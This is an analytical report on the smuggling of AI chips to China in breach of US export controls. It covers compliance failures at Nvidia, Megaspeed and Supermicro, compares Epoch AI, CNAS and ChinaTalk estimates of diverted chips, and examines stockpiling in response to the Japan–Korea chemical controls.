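GAO took these accounts from BIS's summaries of 145 public comments and from interviews with four companies, one outside lawyer and two trade associations. The sample is small and made up of people with an interest in simpler rules, and GAO did not assess how effective the rules were. The report is good evidence of what kinds of checks companies make, but not of how often those checks catch anything.

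Sellers' compliance checks do stop some suspect orders. In one case, prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy servers for China through supposed customers in Thailand (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). In October 2023 one of them ordered 750 servers for $170 million, and 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence. The seller's compliance controls stopped the order, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. Refused orders rarely become public, so the total is unknown.

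For most of 2025, Nvidia said publicly that it had seen no evidence of diversion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the systems were too big to smuggle, since a Blackwell system (the generation after the H100's) weighs nearly two tonnes, and that smugglers would lose access to Nvidia's parts and repairs. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, reports that in August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over the smuggling of 74 Blackwell servers worth nearly $40 million to China. The case is a counterexample to Huang's argument about size. At about $540,000 each, these were probably eight-chip servers, which are far lighter than the racks he described.

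The argument about repairs is better, because large clusters do need spare parts. But a smuggler can cover the cost of losing support if the resale price is high enough. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, suggests that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

The same New York Times investigation describes Nvidia's checks on its customers. Gregory Allen, then a researcher at a Washington think tank, said four Nvidia executives told him in spring 2025 that the company looked at where customers were incorporated, who was backing them, whether they had Chinese owners and whether they had enough electricity to run the chips. Nvidia also requires buyers of high-end servers to certify how and where they will use them, and to accept inspections. About three dozen of its 42,000 employees are on its global trade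 compliance team. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would appoint a chief compliance officer and require buyers outside the United States to use software that identifies where their servers are.

Government vetting has problems too. In 2026 the Commerce Department cleared a Chinese company called New Matrix to assemble H200 chips into servers. New York Times reporters visited its listed address and found it empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

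### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia. A routine customer check would have revealed several oddities, most of them reported in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). The company changed its name from 7Road International in March 2023. Its assets then grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Its sole owner was another Singapore company, formed in October 2023, and the same two people were the only listed officers of both. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that Megaspeed began as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business.

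It was harder to find out who ran Megaspeed. Media reports said that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman (no relation to Jensen Huang), stepped down as managing director in late 2023. Nvidia told the New York Times in late 2025 that she was a sales executive. Singapore's government says she had been chief executive, chairperson and one of the company's key controllers, and its police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that understated her role. C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses public records, could establish only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

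The best-known evidence of missing chips is Bloomberg's finding, quoted by Epoch AI, that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (the type of processor used for AI) between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports.

The first count comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that a commercial data firm compiled, according to Crypto News Navigator. The second comes from Nvidia's catalogue of equipment at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 is not a count of smuggled chips, because servers still in transit, or delivered after Nvidia's visit, would appear only in the first count. But most of the Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months earlier, and Nvidia's teams had seen only a few thousand of them in data centres, which weakens these explanations. The low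 end of Epoch AI's estimate is that none of the missing chips were diverted.

The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* describes a partial timeline published by the US government. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed, and Nvidia put it on an internal "no sell" list. So Nvidia had serious doubts about this customer by June 2025. Huang nevertheless denied in November 2025 that chips were being diverted. His public denial was much more confident than Nvidia's internal decision, although the company's suspicion doesn't prove that Megaspeed diverted chips.

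The block also did not stop the shipments. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* cites shipping records showing that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware, mostly listed as containing Blackwell chips, reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. The newspaper says Nvidia has not explained why the shipments continued, but Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that Nvidia has argued the Commerce Department gave it permission. If that is right, both the seller and the regulator knew where the hardware was going. It is unclear whether Nvidia shipped it directly or other companies did.

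Knowledge was uneven inside Nvidia too. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators he believed that Jensen Huang, the chief executive, had withheld information from him, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, said that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export compliance, but that Teter had said it wasn't really him (Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*). Both accounts are politicians' summaries of closed interviews, so they deserve some caution.

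BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" of the company "being or becoming involved" in diversion, which is not a finding that diversion took place. A US criminal investigation continues. Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls, and Huang told lawmakers that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China.

### The Supermicro indictment

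The evidence in the Supermicro case is stronger, though most of it is still untested in court. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment, which alleges that a company in South-East Asia, acting on the defendants' instructions, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and sent many of them on to China.

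The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. They also say in the indictment that "most" of the servers went to China, so Epoch AI assumes the value of those servers was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

If the allegations are true, two people at Supermicro knew where the servers were going and the compliance team did not. The defendants allegedly gave the team false documents naming the South-East Asian company as the final user. When the team's auditors visited in August 2025, they were shown non-working replicas. The defendants then allegedly set up some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. A company can therefore ask the right questions and visit the right warehouse and still be deceived about where its products go,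 especially if one of its own executives is helping the customer.

Some signs did not depend on the paperwork. According to the indictment, the customer had nowhere to store or use so many servers. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the customer supplied one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned in 2024 and 2025. Comparing a customer's purchases with its data centre space and electricity supply is a fairly simple check, and Nvidia had told Allen it looked at electricity.

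Only Sun has admitted guilt, pleading guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company said in August that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme, but that does not cover Liaw, who has left the board.

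### TSMC and the Huawei processors

A foundry is unusual because it sees the whole design of a product but may know nothing about its final buyer. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuit) inside one of Huawei's AI processors. This discovery led to Huizenga's figure of 1.5 million chips.

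TSMC informed the Commerce Department. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had stopped shipments to the firm. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

TSMC later told investors that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about who ends up using its chips. That is true of where the chips go, but TSMC also had the design files, knew how large and complex the processor was, and could have asked why the customer needed it. There is no public finding that TSMC knew Huawei was involved. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring foundries to do more checks before they ship.

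### Applied Materials and Exyte

Applied Materials, a large American maker of chipmaking equipment, knew its customer was SMIC in China. After BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, the company sent ion implanters to its South Korean subsidiary for further assembly and testing, and then on to SMIC. (An ion implanter fires charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties.) BIS alleged that the company made 54 of these shipments from Korea between March 2021 and June 2022, all without a licence, according to a legal summary on Mondaq (2026).

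Applied Materials' trade specialists had concluded that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines, so they no longer counted as American. BIS replied that this is a customs test that does not appear in the EAR. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, the second-largest penalty BIS has imposed. Mondaq values the shipments from Korea at $118.45 million, while Gerut gives a total of $126 million. BIS described the penalty as twice the value of the transactions, which fits the higher figure.

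Better checks on the customer would have made no difference in this case, because the company's files already contained every fact that BIS needed. The company never applied for a licence because it had misread the law.

Exyte, a German engineering company, reported its own violations. BIS alleged that Exyte's Shanghai business had transferred more than 800 items, worth about $2.85 million, to a SMIC company in Beijing without a licence. They were ordinary items, such as flowmeters and pressure transmitters, for building a chip factory. Most buyers could have received them without a licence, but SMIC was on the Entity List. The items were already in China when Exyte's business transferred them, so BIS had no new US export filing to screen.

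Exyte paid a $1.5 million penalty in January 2026, when the legal maximum was more than $5 million. The penalty was about half the value of the goods, while Applied Materials paid twice the value of its goods. The cases differ in other ways, but the credit for disclosure gives companies a reason to come forward. Self-disclosure can therefore uncover violations that BIS's other sources would probably miss, but it can't be used to estimate how common violations are, because the reports come only from companies that searched their records, found a problem and decided to admit it.

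### What companies know about their suppliers

Companies have trouble tracing where their components come from, as well as where their products go. In December 2024 the Commerce Department published a survey on mature-node chips, the older types found in cars, household appliances and medical equipment. Nearly half of the companies surveyed could not determine whether their products contained any chips made by Chinese foundries.

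When a manufacturer doesn't know which foundry made its chips, the reason is usually that it buys finished circuit boards. The markings on the chips identify the brand that sold them, and that brand may use several foundries. These companies had little reason to hide where their chips were made, so a chip seller that cannot name its final users is not necessarily concealing them. Gaps in knowledge like these are normal in the electronics trade.

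Researchers try to fill the gap by reconstructing supplier networks from what companies disclose, usually starting with a commercial database built from financial reports, such as S&P Capital IQ. Financial reports reveal big relationships better than small ones. In the United States, for example, a listed company must disclose when a customer accounts for 10% or more of its revenue, but need not name the customer. The alleged front company in the Supermicro case averaged about 5% of revenue, below that threshold.

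Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, used companies' websites instead. They began with 21,245 semiconductor-related companies in a business database, of which 8,538 had their own websites. They collected archived pages from 2015 to 2025 and kept those that linked to another company in the group and contained words such as "supply" or "partner". They then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify whether each page described a supplier, a partner or an owner, and instructed it to record nothing if the page was ambiguous. The resulting network contained just over 1,300 companies.

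The researchers tested the model on hand-labelled pages. When the model reported a business relationship, it was right 88% of the time (precision), and it found 70% of the pages that described one (recall). When it also had to identify the type and direction of the relationship, precision rose to 92% but recall fell to 65%.

They also compared their supplier links with S&P's. Among the companies that appear in both sources, the numbers were:

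| | Supplier links |
|---|---|
| Found on company websites | 1,692 |
| Listed by S&P Capital IQ | 3,031 |
| In both | 380 |

The overlap is 2.3 times what chance would produce, so both methods are finding real links. But S&P has only 22% of the links found on the websites, and the websites have only 13% of the links in S&P. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many animals they have failed to catch. The same calculation gives about 13,500 links among these companies, of which the two sources together found about a third. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the sources are independent and free of errors, and neither is quite true.

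Köse and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in their data. The network has no quantities or prices, so a trial order looks the same as a billion-dollar contract. Companies with little online presence are missing, and it is often impossible to tell which national branch of a multinational is involved. TSMC, the most important foundry in the world, was absent from the web archive for technical reasons, so they added its press releases separately.

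The main difficulty in using this method for export controls is that companies choose what to put on their websites. The researchers found a sharp fall in links between Chinese and American companies in 2024 and 2025, which they attribute to trade restrictions and political tension. Some of those companies may have stopped trading with each other, but others may still trade and no longer mention it online. A front company would be even less likely to publish its real customers. The method is better suited to mapping who depends on whom in lawful trade. For suspected diversion, the customs and company records used in the Megaspeed investigations are more promising, because businesses have to file them.

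## How many controlled chips have reached China illegally?

Nobody has counted the AI chips that reached China in breach of US export rules, and published estimates have very wide ranges. The most detailed estimate, from an Epoch AI study of April 2026, is that chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025. The researchers think there is a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

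Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100e by then through lawful purchases and its own production. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power at the low end of the interval and more than half at the high end.

These figures cover only chips and servers that physically entered China. They leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries and the TSMC-made components in Huawei's AI chips, which researchers usually count as part of Huawei's own production.

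Researchers can estimate the number of smuggled chips in two ways, which would give the same total if both worked perfectly. They can add up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted from lawful supply chains outside China, or they can estimate how many people sell restricted chips inside China and how many each one sells. Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips and many sellers advertise, which makes the Chinese market easier to observe.

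### The known cases

Epoch began with a database of 12 alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Together the cases involve about 157,000 chips, or about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch based the conversion on each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers, so a B200, from the Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s, and an A100, from the generation before the H100, counts as about 0.3.

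Two cases account for nearly 90% of this total. Epoch attributes about 141,000 H100e to the alleged Supermicro scheme and 111,000 to the hardware missing at Megaspeed. The other ten cases range from about 10,000 H100s linked to a company called Aperia down to six A100s linked to a college student.

Both figures are high-end estimates because they assume that all of the Supermicro servers and all of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China. Reuters later examined records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, but the records did not show that any hardware had reached China, according to Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*.

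### From known cases to a total

To get from the known cases to a total, Epoch makes two adjustments. It reduces the figure because some allegations will prove false or exaggerated, and it increases the figure because some smuggling never comes to light. In simplified form:

estimated total = known cases × accuracy ÷ detection rate

Epoch uses a median of 80% for accuracy, the share of the alleged quantity that is real. It uses a median of about 25% for the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that authorities or journalists have made public. The study's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

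An accuracy of 80% reduces the 282,000 H100e to about 226,000. The table divides this figure by several detection rates, then repeats the calculation with smaller figures for the two largest cases.

| Detection rate | All cases at full size | Supermicro and Megaspeed reduced |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 | 612,000 |
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |

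Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Lowering the assumed rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimated total by eight, while moving across Epoch's accuracy range (61% to 94%) changes it by about half. The discrepancy between the text and the footnote affects the low end of the estimate but hardly changes the middle.

Epoch's own median for this method, about 530,000 H100e, is well below 902,000, mostly because of the smaller figures in the last column. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that as few as half of the Supermicro servers, and none of the missing Megaspeed chips, went to China. Taking the midpoint of each range lowers the known cases from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e, and the middle estimate from 902,000 to 612,000. The remaining difference probably comes from the shape of the distributions in Epoch's model, a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random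 value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to show how the totals spread out.

Epoch based its detection rate partly on research into other hidden offences, which suggests that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud are detected. Epoch argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because when investigators catch a repeat offender, they can also find that person's earlier shipments. This is a good reason to expect a higher detection rate than for a crime that police can discover only as it happens, but we can't infer from it whether the rate is 15% or 50%. We can't determine the rate from BIS's inspections either, because they are not a random sample.

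Delays in making cases public also lead to undercounting. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the alleged front company long before the indictment revealed the case, so a database compiled in between would have missed half of what Epoch now counts.

In November 2026, after Epoch's study, the technology news site The Information alleged that a network of companies had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. The chips were H100s, H200s and some A100s, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, which adds that Reuters could not verify the report. The network allegedly included Megaspeed, but Epoch assumed that Megaspeed's missing chips were mostly Blackwells, so the two sets may not overlap much.

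If the allegation is true, and most of these chips arrived by the end of 2025, the known cases would total around 500,000 H100e. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 would then include little undetected smuggling, so the true total would probably be higher. If the allegation is wrong or exaggerated, it is no reason to change the estimate. Smaller cases are still emerging. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged the owner of a computer supplier with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

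### Counting sellers in China

Epoch's other method is to multiply the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Epoch adapted it from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Epoch bases its estimate of the number of sellers on newspaper investigations. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on Chinese online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. The next month the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. Epoch uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024. It widens the range to 20–200 for 2025 because reporters published fewer counts that year.

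There is much less evidence on how many chips each seller handles. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Epoch uses CNAS's range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year per seller, and the upper figure is almost 60 times the lower.

A simple calculation for 2024 multiplies the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, to get 117,000 chips. Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through the visible market, because some buyers arrange their own smuggling and never deal with a seller whom a reporter could find. Dividing by 0.82 raises the total to about 143,000 chips. The full simulation tends to give higher totals, because a few very large sellers can raise the total by much more than small sellers can lower it.

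Epoch treats April to July 2025 separately because Nvidia needed a licence to sell its H20 to China in those months and demand for smuggled chips rose. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips over the period, which Epoch converts to about 44,000 H100e. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million. Epoch raises its upper limit for the period to a rate of 40,000 chips a year to allow for sellers of this size.

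Estimates could be too high or too low. They may count the same chip twice if it passes from one broker to another, and sellers may exaggerate their business to a reporter or a potential customer. But sellers who deal only with customers they already know don't need to advertise, so estimates may miss their sales.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, listings for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for individual cards about 400. This implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers could advertise the same stock, or advertise chips they would obtain only after a customer paid. The figure also measures stock, not annual sales, so it is better evidence that a large market exists than of any particular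 total.

### How Epoch combines the two

The seller method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e (90% interval: 230,000 to 2.3 million), and the case method gives about 530,000 (180,000 to 1.6 million). Epoch gives more weight to the case method because indictments contain specific quantities, but its combined median of 660,000 is closer to the seller method's.

Epoch's combined median is higher than the average of the two simulations' medians because Epoch averages random draws from the simulations and then takes the median of those averages. Both simulations occasionally produce very high totals. A very high draw raises an average a lot, but a low draw cannot lower it as much because totals cannot go below zero.

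Averaging also makes the range look narrower than either method alone would justify. The combined low end of 290,000 is above the low end of both methods. This is reasonable if the two methods' errors are unrelated and so partly cancel out. But if one of the methods is right and we don't know which, the low end should be between 180,000 and 230,000, and the high end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million.

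The errors in the two methods are probably somewhat related. Five of the cases in the diversion database also appear in Epoch's evidence on sales within China. Epoch notes that some of the servers in the Financial Times investigation may be the same ones that prosecutors described in the Supermicro indictment, since the sellers repeatedly mentioned Supermicro products. Epoch averages the two methods rather than adding them, so the overlap does not lead to double counting, but it does make the rough agreement between the methods weaker support than it first appears.

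### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS estimated smuggling only for 2024, with a median of about 140,000 chips. Its model includes two routes. In one, smugglers use shell companies to buy fairly small batches from resellers outside China. In the other, they set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large volumes directly from server makers or chip companies, and send part of each purchase to China.

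ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, used a similar simulation for 2025 and CNAS's figure for 2024. It appeared after the Supermicro indictment of March 2026. The table follows Epoch's comparison, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 140,000 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
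| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | – | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

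The single-year medians do not add up exactly to the two-year medians, which is normal for skewed distributions. Epoch calculated the two-year chip total in the ChinaTalk column by combining CNAS's simulation for 2024 with ChinaTalk's for 2025.

The estimates agree better on the number of chips smuggled than on their computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e). For 2024 and 2025 together, Epoch's chip count is 23% higher than the one in the ChinaTalk column, but its H100e figure is 47% higher. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which models the smugglers carried. For 2024, Epoch assumed that about 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67% and counted more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumed a larger share of Blackwells than ChinaTalk did.

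ChinaTalk also counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100. Under CNAS's assumed mix of chip models, they amount to about 103,000 H100e, which would lower ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 to roughly 415,000 H100e.

The three estimates share much of their evidence, so their overlapping ranges are not three separate measurements. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from CNAS. Epoch's seller method uses CNAS's range for sales per seller and its 2024 range for the number of sellers. All three rely on a small number of newspaper investigations, and both ChinaTalk and Epoch rely on the Supermicro indictment. If the sellers the reporters interviewed exaggerated, all three estimates would be too high.

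These estimates are also sensitive to single cases. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk tried an independent check on its estimate of China's total computing power, which covers smuggled chips, lawful purchases, domestic chips and rented capacity abroad. Its supply-side total was 2.8 million H100e, and a colleague working separately reached nearly the same number by estimating how much computing power Chinese AI models would need. This gives some support to the total but is weak evidence about the smuggled amount, which makes up only 16% of it. If that amount were twice as large, the total would rise to about 3.3 million, still well within ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

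### A check from Chinese and Malaysian trade records

Mirror statistics, which compare two countries' records of the same trade, offer evidence that does not depend on indictments or interviews with sellers. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

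Smuggling could produce a gap in this direction. Smugglers have a reason to mislabel servers leaving Malaysia, especially since 2025, when Malaysia began requiring permits to export or tranship advanced US chips. They have less reason to mislabel them on arrival in China, because China does not enforce the US rules. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that were falsely declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If they had got through, Malaysia's statistics would not have shown them as servers.

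Such gaps can also have innocent explanations. Importing countries often record where a product was made, while exporting countries record where they think it is going. If a factory in Malaysia sends servers to a distributor in Singapore, which then sells them in China, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Hong Kong causes a similar problem because UN trade data list it separately from mainland China, as AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) points out. Goods that only pass through a Malaysian free-trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's ordinary export figures.

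Customs officers in the two countries may also classify the same machine under different codes, as US and Taiwanese officers seem to do. Import values, unlike export values, usually include freight and insurance, but this adds only a few per cent and cannot explain a sixfold difference. Many servers contain no controlled chip, so even a real discrepancy in server trade need not involve AI hardware.

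Epoch equates the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case with 141,000 H100e. At that ratio, the $3.2 billion gap would be roughly 180,000 H100e. It could be as few as 90,000 if the Chinese importers declared grey-market prices, which can be twice as high. Some of the servers behind the gap may also be in Epoch's case database, so adding the amounts could count them twice.

The trade gap therefore fits with large-scale smuggling but does little to narrow the range. It is compatible with a total of 290,000 H100e if Malaysia was a main route, and with a much higher total if most chips went another way. The comparison can detect servers that importers in China declared accurately but exporters in Malaysia did not. It misses servers that were falsely labelled at both ends and servers from other countries.

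Rising shipments into Malaysia are even harder to interpret, because either a boom in Malaysian data centres or smuggling through the country would cause them. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

Seizures give a firm but very small number. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that Malaysian officials have linked one suspected network to at least five cases worth just over $25 million in total. This is less than 1% of the gap in the trade records, so either customs officers catch very little of what is smuggled or much of the gap has another cause.

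### A check from purchase and shipping records

C4ADS searched for individual transactions instead of estimating a total. In Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the companies selling them had no credentials to do so. In trade records from 2023 to 2025, it identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

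Together these records cover about $15 million of goods, compared with $2.5 billion in the Supermicro allegations alone. C4ADS could find only purchases and shipments that had been recorded and made available, so the difference doesn't mean that Epoch's estimate is too high. Public universities publish many of their purchases, while private AI companies, which probably buy far more chips, do not. Trade records helped only when the description identified the chip, so a smuggled server described as "electric components" would not appear in the results.

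One large transaction can also dominate a small sample. The Hong Kong company Profit New Limited handled $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, about 65% of the value of all the shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some records lacked a weight or freight cost, or gave suspiciously round values. Vietnam's chip-testing plants could explain why some chips went there from Taiwan, but not why restricted chips then went on to Hong Kong.

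C4ADS's records are more useful for identifying buyers and routes than for estimating volume. Most of the buyers it found have links to the Chinese government and defence industry, which neither the trade gap nor the number of online sellers could have shown.

Occasionally someone can trace a particular machine along its whole route. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips from a Shanghai data centre to a customer in Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte had supplied the rack as a sample in late 2025, and said it had the required export permits and the customer's agreement not to resell to restricted destinations. Serial numbers are much better evidence than customs codes, but Gigabyte could identify the customer only because someone had found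 the rack in Shanghai.

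## How did firms stockpile and redesign products around each new rule?

Buyers who expect to lose access to a product can stockpile it while sales are still legal. Sales figures include these purchases but don't show which chips were bought for immediate use and which for storage. Sellers can redesign the product so that the rule no longer covers it.

### Stockpile or switch supplier?

In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan announced that its companies would need government approval for every shipment of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japan never blocked supplies, so Korean companies were reacting mainly to the fear of losing access. Japan lifted the controls in June 2023. *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) uses Korean customs data to examine how the companies responded. In the table, 1 is the average value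 of imports from Japan in the 18 months before the announcement.

| | Photoresist | Fluorinated polyimide | Hydrogen fluoride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's share of Korean imports, before | 94% | 45% | 43% |
| Imports from Japan, July 2019 | 1.92 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| Imports from Japan, average to December 2020 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Japan's share of Korean imports, after | 94% | 40% | 11% |

Korean companies stockpiled photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. Imports from Japan nearly doubled in the month of the announcement, fell by 66% two months later and stayed low for half a year. Companies switched to other suppliers for hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon. They did some of both with fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic. Imports rose slightly at first, and then buyers partly moved to Chinese suppliers.

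The customs data can mislead about both responses. Belgium's share of Korea's photoresist imports rose by about seven percentage points, but this may not reflect a switch away from Japan. Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time, and Samsung had bought six to ten months' supply from a Belgian company with a Japanese owner. For hydrogen fluoride, China's share of Korean imports rose by 20 percentage points even though the value of imports from China fell by about 35%. Kim infers that Korean producers made up some of the shortfall, but their sales do not appear in import records. The new approval process may also have delayed some July deliveries, and a delay looks the same in customs data as a decision to buy less.

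Kim's model explains why the responses differed. A company makes its product from two versions of an input, one from Japan and one from elsewhere. Every two weeks it decides how much of each to use and how much to order. An order takes two weeks to arrive, so the company can use only what it already has. Its stock of each version changes as follows:

next stock = (1 − δ) × (current stock − amount used + amount ordered)

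Here δ is the share of the stock lost in each period, which Kim sets at 1.3%. The announcement makes extra stock more valuable because Japan might refuse the next shipment. But the new paperwork also makes Japanese supplies more expensive, which makes the alternative more attractive. The company's response depends on how likely a refusal seems, how much it relied on Japan, how easily it can switch between the two, and how much the cost rises. A company that gets nearly all its photoresist from Japan cannot replace it quickly, so it stocks up.

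The model predicted July imports of 2.02, 1.29 and 0.20 for the three chemicals, close to the actual figures. Kim chose the perceived risk of refusal partly to fit what happened after the announcement, so the match is weaker support for the model than it would otherwise be. In another test, Kim assumed that all three chemicals were equally easy to replace and faced the same cost increase, so they differed mainly in Japan's initial share. The model still predicted the surge in photoresist, but it predicted 0.61 for hydrogen fluoride instead of 0.17. Dependence on one supplier therefore seems to be a good guide to who will stockpile, but a poorer guide to how fast other buyers will leave.

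Kim then applied the model to 12 other chemicals that Japan had not restricted. The model predicted that companies would stockpile those for which Japan supplied more than about 70% of imports. Imports of several of these, including phosphoric acid, jumped in the months after the announcement, which suggests that companies were preparing for restrictions that Japan never imposed.

Chinese companies have also acted out of fear of future rules. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Chinese memory maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work replacing American technology in 2019, when no significant US control applied to YMTC. China has had few alternatives to foreign suppliers for the most advanced chips, memory and machines, so Kim's model would predict stockpiling.

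### How long a stockpile lasts

The basic arithmetic is simple:

months a stock lasts = size of stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly new supply)

If new supply is at least as large as use, the stock never runs out.

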